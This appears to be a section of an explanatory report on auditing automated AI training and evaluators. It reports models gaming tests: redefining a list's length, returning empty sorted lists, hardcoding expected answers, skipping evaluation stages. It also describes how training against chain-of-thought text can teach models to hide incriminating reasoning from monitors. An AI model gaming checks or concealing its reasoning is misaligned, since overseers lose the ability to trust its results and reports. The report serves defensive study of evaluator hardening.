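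For the largest models, even a second training run is usually too expensive. *Barbarians at the Gate* gives training across thousands of chips as an example of a task too costly for automated search, and the same cost limits human reviewers. Developers therefore have to compare small models and hope the results hold for larger ones, though in the search for Lion they often did not.

### Examining the trained model

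Some faults don't show up in the training scores, only in how the finished model behaves. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that a language model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) concerns this effect in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. A reviewer who found a flawed coding test would therefore also have to check how the model behaves outside coding.

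Such checks can easily miss a fault if they are run under the wrong conditions. Helff and colleagues also gave their train puzzles to finished models. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced no shortcuts when it was set to reason briefly, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest, so a test at only the lowest setting would have missed the problem. Across all the models, there were 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half.

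Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In 2025, OpenAI described using a second model to monitor an agent's chain of thought and actions while the agent trained on programming tasks. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests. The agent had found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments before staff noticed them.

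Monitoring a model's chain of thought for cheating depends on keeping that text out of the reward function. Otherwise, training can teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts while it keeps cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid such training, but both have done it by accident.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two errors at Anthropic. The larger one exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the earlier one.

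OpenAI accidentally let grading models read the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the company discovered this only after it built a system to detect such errors automatically and ran it on past training. OpenAI's analysis found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects.

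These cases matter for machine-designed training whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. The training did not crash, and the models were later released or used. A reviewer could have read the reward function's formula and seen nothing wrong, because the fault was in which text the function received.

### Auditing the evaluator

An evaluator that has worked well for people can fail when a search starts to use it. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 passes by exploiting a flaw. A team that tests 50 programs a year has about a 0.5 percent chance of encountering such a program in that year, so it could reasonably think the evaluator is sound. For a search that makes 20,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one is

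1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86 percent. If the exploit also scores higher than honest programs, the search will choose it as the winner.

Most real candidates are edits of earlier ones, so they are not independent. This can lower the chance of an exploit if the search keeps trying similar programs, or raise it, since edits of a program that slightly exploits a flaw may exploit it more.

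A second check helps a lot if it fails on different programs from the first. If it catches 99 of every 100 exploits that pass the first, only one candidate in a million is an exploit that passes both, and the chance of at least one such exploit in 20,000 tries falls to about 2 percent. If both checks miss the same exploits, the chance stays at 86 percent.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Reward hacking was a frequent failure, even though AlphaEvolve could not edit the mathematicians' evaluators. In one case, a program defined its own list type and changed what the list's length meant.

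Suppose an evaluator gives a program one point for every sphere it packs around another, and counts the spheres by reading the length of the list the program returns. The program could return five spheres in a list whose length reads as 500. The evaluator's code would be unchanged and would look correct. Copying the spheres into an ordinary list before counting them would prevent this, but only someone who had thought of the trick would add that step.

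The AlphaEvolve team built a critique agent to help users find such flaws. Before a search starts, the agent reads the experiment's set-up and looks for patterns that led to reward hacks in the past. It was good at catching common hacks, but others still emerged during the searches. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The Google DeepMind study doesn't count how many hacks the agent caught or missed, and it acknowledges that the evidence for such tools is limited.

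The mathematicians dealt with the remaining hacks by starting with short searches, looking at the results, correcting the evaluator and searching again. This works well in geometry, where an expert can look at a picture and see that two spheres overlap. There is no such picture of a new loss or update rule, so the reviewer has to train a model to see any result, and may then need further tests to notice that something is wrong.

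*Barbarians at the Gate* recommends combining several signals, such as correctness, speed and robustness, and adding tests designed to provoke cheating. This advice comes partly from a search for code to detect failures in teams of AI agents, in which some candidates scored highly by skipping a stage of the evaluation. Gabor and colleagues recount an older example of why one signal is rarely enough. A system that was supposed to repair a sorting program produced one that always returned an empty list, because the evaluator checked only whether the output was in order. A second test, checking that the output contained the same items as the input, would have rejected it.

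The paper also recommends varied workloads and a series of increasingly realistic tests, starting with those that need the fewest resources. When one of its searches used only one pattern of computer availability, the resulting program did worse on other patterns. In a blog post about the paper, Marc Brooker (2025) points out that computer systems designers have overfitted to benchmarks for decades. He expects testing to become the most important part of a software engineer's work.

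Evaluators that wrongly reject good work can encourage cheating, so making an evaluator stricter can do harm if the new tests are wrong. Nine of the EvilGenie problems had faulty tests, which in some cases accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the 145 with sound tests. A reviewer therefore has to check both that correct solutions pass and that bad ones fail.

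Machines can also do some of this auditing. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* proposes an automated process in which one side attacks an evaluator and the other repairs it, since earlier defences were manual and made for a single task. This should find many more flaws than a person would think of, but it will miss any that the attacker can't find.

### How far automated reviewers can replace people

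There is a good case that automated review will catch more than people do. Tests can run on every change, and fatigue doesn't affect them or model reviewers, whereas the software company's human reviewers approved more and more code without comment. OpenAI's scan found errors that its staff had missed in several models. Language models that read the code also caught the hinge-loss kernel that the hidden tests had missed. Readable code is easier for both models and people to review.

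The case is weaker when the author and the reviewer are the same model, as in Anthropic's experiment on alignment failures, because both are likely to have the same blind spots. A reviewer from another developer would probably share fewer of them. A test with an exact answer doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Automated reviewers also need someone to decide what counts as a fault. OpenAI could scan for exposed chains of thought because people there had already decided that training on them was a mistake. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a test accepts only one of several correct answers, and an agent edits it to accept them all. Gabor and colleagues normally count such tampering with the evaluator as reward hacking, but they acknowledge that this edit could be harmless or even desirable.
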